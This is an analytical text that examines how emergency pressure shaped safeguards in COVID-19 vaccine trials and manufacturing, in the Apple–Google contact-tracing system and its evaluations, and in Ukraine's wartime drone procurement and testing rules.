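A company that waited alone risked losing orders and prestige to a rival that applied early, but that risk was smaller if all nine waited. The pledge was a rare case of competitors agreeing to keep a safeguard that their own government might have let them drop. It was less restrictive than agreeing on a common release date, because each company could apply as soon as it had the evidence.

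Dyer points out that the pledge did not commit the companies to publishing their trial data, and that they could still apply to regulators before the scheduled end of a trial. The pledge also included no penalty for breaking it and no minimum period for monitoring side effects. AstraZeneca paused a vaccine trial for safety reasons within hours of the announcement, according to Law360's *Big Pharma CEOs Vow No Shortcuts On COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020).

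On 6 October, the FDA filled the most important gap by asking companies for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose, which meant that at least half the participants had to reach two months. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020), it also wanted at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, to provide some evidence about serious illness.

The White House had reportedly blocked the stricter guidance. RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) reports that the FDA first disclosed some of its advice in briefing papers for an advisory meeting, then issued the guidance hours later. Two administration officials denied that anyone had blocked it. Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job", Roll Call reported. The guidance was not legally binding, but nine leading companies had already publicly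 promised to meet the FDA's requirements.

Krause and Gruber (2020), who both worked in the FDA's vaccine office, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects plausibly linked to vaccines usually begin within six weeks, so two months would leave time to notice and investigate them. It would also show whether protection faded almost immediately. Krause and Gruber accepted a case for waiting longer, since some of the technologies had never been part of a licensed vaccine. The World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data, and some of the FDA's own advisers also thought two months was too short (FDA, 2020).

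Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, once it had followed participants for long enough. The follow-up rule therefore delayed the application by less than two weeks, at a time when the company had only a few million doses ready.

| Vaccine | People in the trial | Cases among vaccinated people | Cases in placebo group | Efficacy | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
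| Pfizer/BioNTech | About 43,500 | 8 | 162 | 95% | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | About 30,400 | 11 | 185 | 94% | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | About 43,800 | 116 | 348 | 67% | 27 February 2021 |

In each trial the two groups were about the same size, so the efficacy is roughly one minus the ratio of cases in the vaccine group to cases in the placebo group. For Pfizer this is 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine required one dose instead of two, and its figure covers only moderate to severe illness. It was also tested against newer variants of the virus, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

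Longer follow-up continued, but with fewer unvaccinated participants for comparison. Krause and Gruber had argued that trials should keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible, and that emergency authorisation alone was not a reason to vaccinate them. Within months, however, most placebo recipients in the Pfizer and Moderna trials had received a vaccine. Asking them to stay unprotected during a deadly winter would have been hard, but researchers lost much of their best evidence on long-term effects.

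### The rule of three

A trial can be large enough to prove that a vaccine works and still miss a rare side effect. If the side effect strikes a fraction p of people, the chance of seeing no case among n vaccinated people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If no cases appear among 20,000 vaccinated people, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, or 1 in 6,667. At that rate, vaccinating 100 million people would cause 15,000 cases. The FDA's guidance asked for safety follow-up on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, according to TechTarget's *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Seeing no cases among 3,000 people would rule out only rates above about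 1 in 1,000.

The side effects that mattered in 1976 and 2021 were far rarer than either limit.

| Side effect | Approximate rate | Expected cases in 20,000 people | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome, 1976 vaccine | 10 per million people | 0.2 | 82% |
| Severe allergic reaction, Pfizer | 11 per million doses | 0.2 | 80% |
| Clots with low platelets, Johnson & Johnson | 2 per million doses | 0.04 | 96% |
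| Heart inflammation, males aged 12–29 after a second messenger RNA dose | 41 per million doses | 0.8 | 44% |

The last row assumes that all 20,000 participants are young males. The real trials had far fewer young males, so they were much more likely to miss the problem. The Pfizer and Moderna trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines, which made allergic reactions harder to find.

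Running the trials for six months instead of two, as some had argued for, would have helped little, because the clots usually appeared within about two weeks and the heart inflammation within days of the second dose. Johnson & Johnson would have had to vaccinate about 1.5 million people in its trial to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of the clots.

Even one case would not have been enough to link a vaccine to blood clots. In October 2020 Johnson & Johnson paused its trial after a vaccinated 25-year-old man developed a clot in the veins of his brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Investigators could not tell whether the vaccine was responsible, and the trial resumed.

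### The pause of April 2021

By 12 April 2021, Americans had received about 6.8 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Doctors had reported six cases of blood clots with low platelets among recipients, all in women aged 18 to 48, one of whom had died. This combination is rare enough that six cases were hard to dismiss as chance. European regulators had also just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used a similar modified virus, so monitoring of that vaccine helped officials to recognise the danger in Johnson & Johnson's.

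On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause. Nearly all vaccination sites stopped, although the agencies had not ordered them to. The agencies used the time to look for other cases and to warn doctors against treating patients with heparin, a common clot drug, because it could make this condition worse.

By 23 April the agencies had found 15 cases in about 8 million doses, all in women. The estimated risk was 7 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49, and much lower in older women. The agencies decided that the benefits still outweighed the risks and lifted the pause, with a new warning. That assessment changed as more cases emerged, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not take another COVID-19 vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination.

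Critics argued that the pause would frighten people away from vaccination. Demand for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine remained weak, but demand for the others was falling too, so it is hard to say how much the pause contributed. Health officials could more easily stop using one vaccine because the government had supported different designs, and Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines were still available.

The heart inflammation emerged in the same way. Doctors in Israel and the United States reported cases in the spring, mostly in young men after a second dose of a messenger RNA vaccine. In June the FDA added a warning but kept both vaccines in use.

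### Two vaccines in one factory

The programme's most expensive failure happened at a Baltimore factory where a contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, made the active ingredients for the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Emergent reached an initial agreement with Johnson & Johnson in April 2020. Emergent BioSolutions (2021) told the FDA that the government then paid it to reserve capacity and directed it to give some of that capacity to AstraZeneca. Because the need was urgent, both vaccines went straight into full-scale production.

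The government already knew that the plant had problems when it awarded Emergent a $628 million contract in May 2020. FDA inspectors had found untrained employees and inadequate separation between areas the month before, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report that Democratic staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis wrote using internal emails and inspection records.

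In June both drug companies audited the plant and found its contamination controls deficient. That month the Emergent executive in charge of manufacturing told a colleague privately that "room to improve is a huge understatement". The companies signed their main contracts in July anyway, relying on Emergent's promises to correct the faults. In October and November, Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbial contamination. AstraZeneca's specialists concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame.

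On 5 March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found an abnormal test result in one of its batches. Further tests showed that the batch contained the virus used in AstraZeneca's vaccine.

FDA inspectors spent nine days at the plant in April. Their record, which the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis published as an exhibit, lists nine groups of problems. In about a month, one worker entered both vaccines' production areas on the same day 19 times, and only one shower was recorded. Security cameras filmed employees dragging unsealed bags of waste from AstraZeneca's area past raw materials for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Emergent brought one of the vaccines into the building without first checking whether the building could decontaminate all its waste.

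The inspectors also faulted Emergent's investigation for not considering that an operator who weighed materials for the contaminated batch had visited both areas that day. Emergent said it had tested every batch made at the plant and found the other vaccine's virus in only that one.

Emergent had also hidden some problems from the FDA. According to an outside consultant, employees removed tags marking a possible quality fault from two containers about an hour before inspectors toured the plant in February 2021, and put them back that evening. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, later told the committee's staff "shame on us" for assuming that Emergent's experience would be enough.

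These failures wasted a great deal of vaccine but do not appear to have injured anyone. Woodcock wrote in *FDA Continues Important Steps to Ensure Quality, Safety and Effectiveness* that the FDA had not yet authorised the plant, and that none of its COVID-19 vaccine had gone out for use in the United States by the end of the inspection. She added that the FDA's actions over the plant were unrelated to its review of the clots. The FDA later authorised two batches for use after reviewing plant records and test results, but still withheld approval from the plant. Emergent had started production early, but its vaccine still had to pass a final test and receive outside approval.

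The total loss was 525 million doses, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022).

| When Emergent made them | Vaccine | Doses lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2021 halt | Johnson & Johnson | About 195 million | Poor quality control |
| Before the halt | AstraZeneca | About 45 million | Poor quality control |
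| Before the halt | AstraZeneca | 60 million | Expired in quarantine |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | Johnson & Johnson | 90 million | Batches abandoned or rejected |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | Johnson & Johnson | 135 million | Quality problems found later |

### How much of the loss came from sharing

AstraZeneca's virus could not have contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine if the two companies had used separate factories. Only one batch was confirmed to be contaminated, or about 15 million doses judging by the usual batch size. But sharing a factory also contributed to some of the other losses, because the discovery cast suspicion on other batches and led to the quarantine in which 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired.

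The losses after the restart suggest that the problem was the plant itself. In April 2021 the government had Emergent stop making AstraZeneca's vaccine, and Johnson & Johnson (2021) announced that it was sending more staff to oversee production. Emergent resumed production in August, making only one vaccine under closer supervision. Over the next six months it made 15 batches, about 225 million doses, and lost all of them. Microbes unrelated to the rival vaccine had also ruined earlier batches.

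Many of the warnings also came before AstraZeneca arrived. Adding a second vaccine put more strain on the plant's crowded rooms, its waste system and its many temporary employees, who by Emergent's account had little or no pharmaceutical experience. Doubling production of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine would have caused much of the same strain, but without the risk of mixing two viruses.

Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca shared too little information about the plant they both used. Emergent did not tell AstraZeneca or the government about the contamination until 26 March 2021, three weeks after Johnson & Johnson's abnormal test result. The two vaccine developers had also audited the plant separately in June 2020, within days of each other. Comparing the audits could have shown them that the faults were not confined to one production line. Antitrust law probably would not have prevented the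 comparison, since the Justice Department told the antibody makers in July 2020 that they could discuss contamination risks in a factory.

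## Apple and Google's contact-tracing system, 2020

In the spring of 2020, health agencies tried to slow COVID-19 by contact tracing. Staff asked each infected person whom they had been near, then told those people to stay at home. The interviews took time, and people couldn't name strangers they had sat beside on a bus. Governments and university groups wanted phones to record these contacts instead, using Bluetooth, a short-range radio technology.

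On 10 April Apple and Google, whose operating systems run almost all smartphones, announced that they would build such a system together. They promised tools for health agencies' apps in May and a version built into the phones later (Apple, 2020). According to AppleInsider (2020), agencies received a test version on 29 April and the finished one on 20 May, when 22 countries and several American states had access. Google's chief health officer, Karen DeSalvo, said of the pace that "we are building our wings after we have all jumped off the cliff" (MedCity News, *Apple-Google effort not a panacea for contact tracing*, 2020).

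### Why neither firm could do it alone

Apple restricted how other developers' apps could use Bluetooth. This caused problems for agencies that built their own apps, according to a newspaper report excerpted in American Economic Liberties Project's *Apple and Google are building a virus-tracking system* (2020). Britain's first app did not work with iPhones (Boseley, *England's Covid contact-tracing app will reach 70% of those at risk*, 2020). Only Apple could lift the restriction, and only Google could build the same function into Android.

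The two systems also had to recognise each other's signals. Suppose half the population has iPhones, the other half has Android phones, and people mix at random. A system that works only on iPhones can record at most a quarter of encounters. Two incompatible systems, one for each type of phone, can together record half of encounters, and a common standard can record all of them.

The firms agreed on the signals and the rules, but each wrote its own software, which turned out to matter in 2021.

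### From a random number to an alert

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) and Google's *Exposure Notification Bluetooth Specification* (2020) describe a process with five main steps.

1. Each phone generates a random key every day and uses it to compute a series of identifiers, changing to a new one every 10 to 20 minutes. Without the key, an eavesdropper can't tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
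2. The phone broadcasts its current identifier about four times a second. Other phones scan at least every five minutes and store the identifiers they receive, with the time and the strength of the signal.
3. A person who tests positive can agree to upload their recent daily keys to a health agency's list.
4. Every participating phone downloads the list at least once a day, recomputes the identifiers and compares them with those it has stored.
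5. If some match, the health agency's app uses the length of the contact and the strength of the signal to decide whether to alert the phone's owner.

Phones estimate distance from signal strength, because a radio signal usually weakens as it travels. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), and every 10 dB means a tenfold drop in power. The Swiss app added the minutes with a loss below 50 dB to half the minutes with a loss between 50 and 55 dB, and sent an alert if the total exceeded 15. For example, 12 minutes below 50 dB and 8 minutes between 50 and 55 dB counted as 16 minutes, which triggered an alert.

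### Privacy first, accuracy later

The firms kept the privacy safeguards and built most of them into the design. Users had to switch the system on. It did not collect location data, and apps that used it could not request access to a phone's location. Matching happened on the phone, so no central database recorded who had met whom. The firms also promised to switch the system off, region by region, once it was no longer needed.

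Apple and Google published draft specifications on the day of the announcement and strengthened them within two weeks. In the first draft, Google's *Contact Tracing Bluetooth Specification*, each phone had one lasting key from which it derived all its daily keys. Anyone who obtained that key could have linked all the phone's broadcasts. The revision of 22 April instead gave each phone a new key every day.

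Accuracy got much less attention before the release. The firms acknowledge in their FAQ that signal strength varies with how people hold their phones and gives only an estimate of distance. Switzerland launched its app on 26 May, six days after the release, and Italy and Germany followed by mid-June. Nobody had yet shown in a field trial that the system could identify real exposures, so that test was deferred.

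In June 2020, Leith and Farrell, two computer scientists at Trinity College Dublin, tested the system on a parked double-decker bus (*Measurement-based evaluation of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API for proximity detection*, 2021). Volunteers sat on the bus for four 15-minute sessions, using their phones as commuters would. All 60 pairs of phone positions were within two metres of each other, so a perfect system would have flagged every pair. The Swiss app's rule flagged none. A looser rule, similar to those in the Italian and Irish apps, flagged 5%, or 8% if ten minutes of contact was enough.

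The bus test could not measure false alarms because no two people sat far enough apart. In a companion paper with the same main title, Leith and Farrell (2020) measured them on a Dublin tram, using seven volunteers and 108 pairs of positions, about half of them more than two metres apart.

| App whose rule they applied | Pairs within 2 m flagged | Pairs beyond 2 m flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 0% | 0% |
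| German | 9% | 9% |
| Italian | About 50% | About 50% |

(The paper's abstract says that the German rule flagged nobody, but that result is for a 15-minute threshold. The German app used ten minutes.)

A rule that flags near and distant passengers equally often is no better than choosing passengers at random. Leith and Farrell think the metal walls, floor and ceiling reflected the signals. Changing who held the phones in the same seats could also raise or lower the signal loss by 10 dB. In open air, where power falls with the square of distance, a change of that size could make a phone two metres away appear as close as 0.6 metres or as far as 6.3 metres.

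These tests were small, used only Android phones, and covered two of the hardest settings for Bluetooth. But the apps also had the most to add on public transport, because passengers rarely know one another's names.

### How many infections did it prevent?

The best evidence comes from England and Wales, where the National Health Service (NHS) launched an app built on the joint system on 24 September 2020. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) estimated the app's effect up to the end of 2020 in two ways.

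In their first method, the researchers used the app's 1.7 million alerts and the 6% of alerted people who later tested positive. After adjusting for how early the alerts arrived and how closely people followed them, they estimated that the app had prevented 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. In their second method, they compared neighbouring districts with similar case numbers before the launch to see whether those with more app users had fewer cases afterwards. This gave an estimate of 594,000 cases prevented, with a range of 317,000 to 914,000. About 1.9 million cases were recorded in the period, so the central estimates imply that the app prevented 13% or 24% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred.

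The first figure may be too low, because people who knew their phones were recording contacts may have kept further apart. It also depends heavily on the rate of compliance, which survey estimates put anywhere from 11% to more than 80%. The second figure may be too high, because districts that took up the app may also have become more careful in other ways.

The alerts were clearly better than random overall. The 6% infection rate among people alerted was close to the 6.9% among close contacts whom human tracers found. At that rate, roughly 1.6 million alerts went to people who did not then report a positive test, many of whom may have stayed at home unnecessarily.

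Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, extended the first method to a full year and estimated that the app had prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths. They also compared the app's performance before and after 29 October 2020, when the NHS released a version with a lower threshold for alerts. The number of alerts per infected user rose 2.9 times, and the estimated benefit rose almost as much. The app had therefore been well under half as effective during its first five weeks, as a wave of infections was building. Testing against real infections before the launch might have found a better threshold.

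The system's privacy protections made its effects harder to measure. Kendall (2021), in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app*, wrote that her co-authors had "very little data to work with". They could see daily totals, but not who had met whom, who had stayed at home, or whether one user had entered positive tests on several days. They could compare districts only because users typed in the first half of their postcode. In Canada, Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, likewise had to combine server data with a range of plausible assumptions.

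Privacy was only part of the problem. An agency could have released its app first in randomly chosen districts and compared their case numbers with those elsewhere, without collecting any more data from phones. That would have meant withholding the app from some districts for weeks during an epidemic, as researchers withheld the polio vaccine from some children in the 1954 trial.

### The log on Android phones

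In early 2021 AppCensus, a firm that analyses app privacy, examined the system under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data* reports that Google's software copied every identifier a phone sent or received into the system log, a record engineers use to diagnose crashes. For each identifier received, the software also logged the sending phone's temporary Bluetooth address.

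Ordinary downloaded apps can't read this log, but many apps that manufacturers preinstall can. On one Xiaomi model, 54 of the 77 preinstalled apps that AppCensus identified had permission to read it, and on one Samsung model 89 of 131 did. A company that collected a phone's log could compare it with the public list of infected users' keys and learn whether the owner had reported a positive test. With logs from many phones, it could work out who had met whom. It could also trace some people's movements, because other databases already link Bluetooth addresses to places.

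AppCensus reported the flaw to Google on 19 February. Google's security team decided that it was not serious enough for a reward. According to The Markup's *Google Promised Its Contact Tracing App Was Completely Private—But It Wasn't* (2021), AppCensus said Google had dismissed its concerns until a reporter called in late April, while Google said it had started sending out a fix several weeks earlier. AppCensus said the fix required deleting one line of code. Neither side had evidence that any app had collected the data.

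Outsiders could find the fault only by examining Google's code as it ran on real phones, because the published design was sound. AppCensus found no similar fault on iPhones, which is an advantage of sharing a specification instead of a single program. But iPhone users were still partly exposed, because the common standard let Android phones receive identifiers from nearby iPhones, and the Android phones were logging them.

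### The argument over central data

Many health officials thought the design gave up too much to protect privacy. The phone alerted its owner but not the health agency's tracing team, and nobody could see where infections were clustering. Britain wanted rough locations partly to decide where to build field hospitals and send protective equipment, according to an account posted in *Contact Tracing COVID-19 Infections via Smartphone Apps* (Schneier, 2020). Under the plan in the *NHS App Security Paper*, users who reported symptoms could donate their contact records to a central system, which would calculate the risk of each encounter.

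Apple and Google replied in their launch statement, *Exposure Notification API launches to support public health agencies*, that "user adoption is key to success" and that strong privacy was the best way to encourage it. The first claim is right because the system records an encounter only if both people use it. Doubling the number of users therefore roughly quadruples the number of encounters it can record.

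The evidence for the second part is weaker. Germany's app had more than 16 million downloads within two months, according to The Markup (2020), but *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, published in 2026, notes that uptake in many countries was lower than expected. In England and Wales, active users grew from about 13.5 million to 18 million after some venues had to record their visitors in 2021, and the app offered an easy way to check in. Convenience seems to have attracted people who had not been persuaded by the app's privacy protections. No country tested whether a central database would have put more people off.

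### One design left

Britain briefly had two designs to compare, because it tried its own app on the Isle of Wight and also tested the Apple–Google system. In June 2020 the government announcement *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced* reported problems with both and said that many countries were discovering such problems only after a national launch. OnTheWight, a local news site, quoted Dido Harding, who ran the tracing programme, as saying that the firms' framework was better overall but that the NHS app was better at calculating distance. Britain then adopted the joint system and set out to add its own work on distance. It tried the new app on the Isle of Wight, among NHS volunteers and in a London borough before releasing it nationally.

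Neither haste nor the shared standard prevented a trial, since Britain was in as much of a hurry as its neighbours and its second app used the same standard as theirs. But the discovery about distance came from comparing the joint system with a rival, and after June Britain no longer had a rival system to compare it with.

A single standard helped reviewers by giving them one published design to study, and what they learned applied in every country that used it. But Apple and Google controlled the testing. Google's code was closed at first, and researchers needed Google's approval to use the system. Google approved the Dublin team and later published some of the code. Apple limited each phone to 15 queries a day, while the Dublin team's method needed 34 for each pair of positions, so the team could not repeat its tests on iPhones.

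The NHS needed Apple and Google's approval for the data its app collected, and in 2021 the firms blocked an update that would have let users share some data with a central server, according to Silicon UK's *Android 'Exposes' Covid-19 Contact Tracing Data*. The block enforced a privacy promise the firms had made to users, but it also let the two companies decide what a public health agency could learn from monitoring its own programme.

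Keeping a rival system in full use would have been a poor remedy, because phones on different systems would not have detected one another. A limited trial of both before choosing, as in Britain, has much smaller drawbacks. Agencies that skipped this trial had little leverage later. In a design document, the Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport complained of "suboptimal workarounds" and promised to keep checking whether the Apple–Google system was still the right choice. If the ministry had decided against the system, its own app would have faced Apple's Bluetooth restrictions again.

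## Ukraine's drone makers since 2022

Hundreds of firms make drones for Ukraine's army, whereas Apple and Google left health agencies with little choice of design, but many of the drones work badly. The country had seven drone manufacturers when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and more than 500 by March 2026, according to the defence ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. The number of firms making electronic warfare equipment, which jams the radio signals that drones depend on, grew from two to 200.

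Before the invasion, state enterprises inherited from the Soviet Union made most of Ukraine's weapons but rarely produced new designs. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites official figures showing that the industry met only 13% of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020. About a fifth of the research projects under way in 2020 had been running for 20 years or more with few results. So some of the delay Ukraine later removed came from corruption and inertia and had not made anyone safer.

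### What the firms share

Most cooperation is organized through Brave1, a technology cluster that the government set up in 2023. Its staff and the armed forces agree on which technologies the army needs, and firms apply for grants to develop them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* describes one round with 53 priorities and grants of UAH 500,000 to UAH 8 million per project (roughly $11,000 to $180,000). Brave1 also puts engineers in touch with the units that use their products. By June 2026 it had registered more than 3,600 developments and helped 300 items through codification, Euromaidan Press reports. Codification gives a product an official NATO stock number, so the army can order it like any other supply.

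Firms also share test ranges. A manufacturer can apply through an online system called Zaliznyy Polygon to use a state range and get help from military specialists. In January 2026 Brave1 opened a secure data room, built with the American software company Palantir, where approved developers can train AI on recordings from the battlefield. Small firms could never collect this much data themselves, but a gap in the recordings could give every AI trained on them the same blind spot.

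Trade associations such as Technological Forces of Ukraine lobby the government on behalf of private makers. Partner states mostly pool money and equipment rather than designs. Latvia and Britain lead a drone coalition that buys drones for Ukraine, and Estonia and Luxembourg lead an IT coalition that supplies communications, computing and cyber defence.

The clearest case of emergency pooling began in October 2025, when the government agreed to let vetted manufacturers produce weapons that the Defence Ministry had developed. *Transfer of Ministry of Defense of Ukraine developments to verified companies* (2025), a notice from the state anti-corruption agency (NACP), says the designs remain state property and have already proved effective in combat. The manufacturers are therefore copying proven designs, as the firms that built the B-17 did.

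Foreign firms have also joined. Under an agreement with Brave1, Airbus will send technology for testing at the front (sUAS News, *Airbus and Brave1 partner to boost Ukrainian defence innovation*, 2026). The European Defence Agency (2026) has €35 million to run trials with Brave1 until the end of 2028, including a campaign in Portugal where companies must keep their systems connected while testers degrade the signal. These trials cannot match the variety of Russian jamming, but system failures during them do not put lives at risk.

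Bringing rival firms together in wartime puts people at physical risk. A Russian missile attack on a defence technology conference in Kyiv killed 11 people and wounded nearly 100, Kushnir reports in *Ukrainian Court Jails Man Behind Kyiv Defense Exhibition Hit By Russian Missiles*.

### Where they still compete

The firms compete for nearly every sale. According to Just Security, the drone makers include 40 to 50 market leaders, none of which has a guaranteed contract. Private firms make about 90% of first-person-view drones, the small, cheap type that an operator steers using video from its camera.

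Soldiers choose many of the drones themselves. In December 2024 the government allowed money for drones to go straight to military units and set aside $650 million for the following 11 months. It planned to make 70% of its 2026 drone purchases through DOT Chain Defence, an online ordering platform, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Lieutenant General Ivan Havryliuk*.

Units can also buy equipment on Brave1 Market, partly with points earned for verified hits and other missions. Rozouvan's *Ukraine showcases new procurement system with UAV acquisition changes* mentions 160 ground robots bought this way. Drone sales through the market exceeded UAH 35 billion (nearly $800 million) in a year, according to РБК-Україна's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, a July 2026 interview with the head of Brave1.

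In March 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov ordered officials to base the ministry's drone requirements on battlefield data. He said this would end the "zoo" of ineffective products that soldiers had to fix in the trenches, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov signs order on new approach to defense procurement of UAVs* (2026).

All this rewards a firm for working closely with the soldiers who fly its drones, but gives it little reason to warn another drone maker about a fault.

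### Approval before the invasion

Ukraine already had a shorter wartime route for new weapons, which the government created with Resolution 345 in February 2015, during the earlier fighting in the east. A 2019 draft order from the Ministry of Defence, *Про затвердження Інструкції з організації проведення випробувань дослідних зразків озброєння*, sets out how trials were supposed to work on both this route and the standard one.

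On the ordinary route, the developer ran preliminary trials, and then a state commission tested the weapon in conditions as close as possible to normal military use and compared it with the requirements the military had set at the start. On the wartime route, a ministry commission mainly checked whether the weapon performed as its maker had declared. This standard is easier to meet, because a weapon can do everything its maker declares and still lack something soldiers need. The draft did not cover military aircraft, so some drones may have followed other rules.

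CSIS estimated how long each stage took before and after the invasion, largely from interviews.

| Stage | Before 2022 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the military needs | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3–20 years | Weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Often 2 weeks for drones, up to 3 months for other products |
| Contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
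| Manufacture and delivery | 2–5 years | 3–12 months |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the new rules, because the older figures include missiles and other complex weapons, while many of the newer products are small drones made from commercial parts. Missiles still take longer to develop. Ukraine's Palyanitsa went from concept to prototype in a year and a half, which was very fast by earlier standards.

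### How the trials went

Officials shortened the drone approval process in several steps. In late 2022, then defence minister Oleksii Reznikov said that approving one or two drones had once taken up to two years and that the army had just cleared seven in 30 days (Egypt Independent, *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*).

In November 2023 Ukraine's Defense Ministry said it would drop a climate test that took at least six months and was meant to show that a weapon would last ten years. The ministry reasoned that new weapons would probably go straight into combat (Ostiller 2023, *Defense Ministry to shorten process of domestic weapons reaching the front*). It promised to keep assessing whether weapons were effective, reliable and safe for their crews. The US Navy had set similar priorities for the proximity fuze.

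Later that month the government amended Resolution 345. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry speeds up supply of new weapons to Armed Forces* describes the old wartime process for supplying new weapons as six stages that could take several months, including about a month to get one order signed. The government abolished that order and set a target of 20 days for the whole process. It also moved testing to the battlefield, and weapons that did well there needed no further tests. State buyers could now purchase the smallest civilian and dual-purpose drones without approval or codification.

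A ministry instruction of May 2024 cut the target to 10 days. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Only five documents* lists what a manufacturer must submit: a description of the product, a test programme, a test report, draft specifications and the design documents. Manufacturers normally do the testing. Those that can't may ask for a military range, which the ministry warns could take longer.

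Since 2022, Ukraine's government has mostly relaxed the checks on what factories deliver. In February 2025, Resolution 176 allowed buyers to accept drones without a government representative present if the maker certified each drone's quality based on its own tests, according to UNN's *The government has allowed the acceptance of UAVs and electronic warfare equipment*. In July 2025, Resolution 902 let ammunition makers skip demonstration trials if a government representative had attended earlier tests and signed the report, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Updated procedure for ammunition codification*.

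Amendments of 2 March 2026 loosened the rules further. They let manufacturers write and approve their own technical specifications, and no longer required buyers of tactical drones and jammers to apply the standard state quality procedures, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a summary by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. The state had introduced a new quality assurance system only two months earlier, according to NAKO's *Defence Procurement*.

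In April 2026, by contrast, the government added a check on new products. The Defence Ministry may now buy them specifically for testing in combat, and may order more only if the units that used them decide they work. NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026) says the rule was a response to the "uncontrolled arrival" of new products at combat units. Ukrinform's *Ukraine eases procurement rules for testing innovative weapons in combat* reports that the procedure also includes systematic collection of feedback from soldiers.

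| Safeguard | Ordinary practice | Wartime practice | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own tests | Before state trials | Before approval | Kept |
| Officials' review of the documents | Several months | 10 days on paper, often longer | Shortened |
| State trials | Before adoption into service | After the war | Deferred |
| Climate test for a ten-year life | Before service | None | Skipped |
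| Ammunition demonstration trial | Before approval | None if officials attended earlier tests | Sometimes skipped |
| Trial in realistic conditions | On a range | In combat | Overlapped with use |
| State quality check on drones | Before delivery | Maker's certificate | Skipped |

The wartime approval expires when the war ends. Officials told CSIS they expect every weapon to go through the full procedure after that, but soldiers will already have used up most of the drones.

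The government made these cuts by decree. They did not result from cooperation between firms, and they apply even to firms that have never worked with Brave1. But they leave drone makers to inspect their own work, as Wright did at Lockland. Ukrainian drone makers have a better reason to be careful than Wright did, because military units can quickly switch suppliers, but only if they notice a fault.

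### Defects and waste

Wartime secrecy makes it hard to tell how much harm the shorter route has done. Ukraine does not publish regular figures on drone or ammunition accidents, and closed drone auctions conceal details about suppliers. Most known cases come from criminal investigators, who look for fraud and have little reason to record honest mistakes.

The best-documented defects involve conventional weapons. In November 2024 the Defence Ministry withdrew tens of thousands of mortar shells made by a state factory after soldiers reported misfires and rounds that fell short. Military representatives traditionally checked quality on site at state factories, but CSIS found that corruption had often made these checks ineffective.

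In another case, the security service accused a former ministry official in July 2026 of helping to buy 250 defective mortars three years earlier, for UAH 182 million (about $5 million at the time). Investigators say the mortars did not perform as the manufacturer had declared and endangered their crews (ForUA, *Чиновник Міноборони закупив бракованих мінометів для ЗСУ на 180 мільйонів*, 2026). No court has yet tested the allegation. If it is true, the case shows what can go wrong when officials rely on a manufacturer's own figures.

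Waste among the private drone makers is better documented than injuries. Ivan Havryliuk, the first deputy defence minister, said that "only a portion" of the army's drones were effective enough, The Odessa Journal reports. NAKO's *Drones, Billions, and Corruption Risks* reports that the anti-corruption agency found some drones had gone through trials, while officials had taken other manufacturers at their word. In August 2025 investigators uncovered inflated contracts for drones and jammers, with kickbacks of up to 30% of the price (112.ua, *NABU Exposes Corruption in Drone Procurement*), though overpricing doesn't show that the drones were defective.

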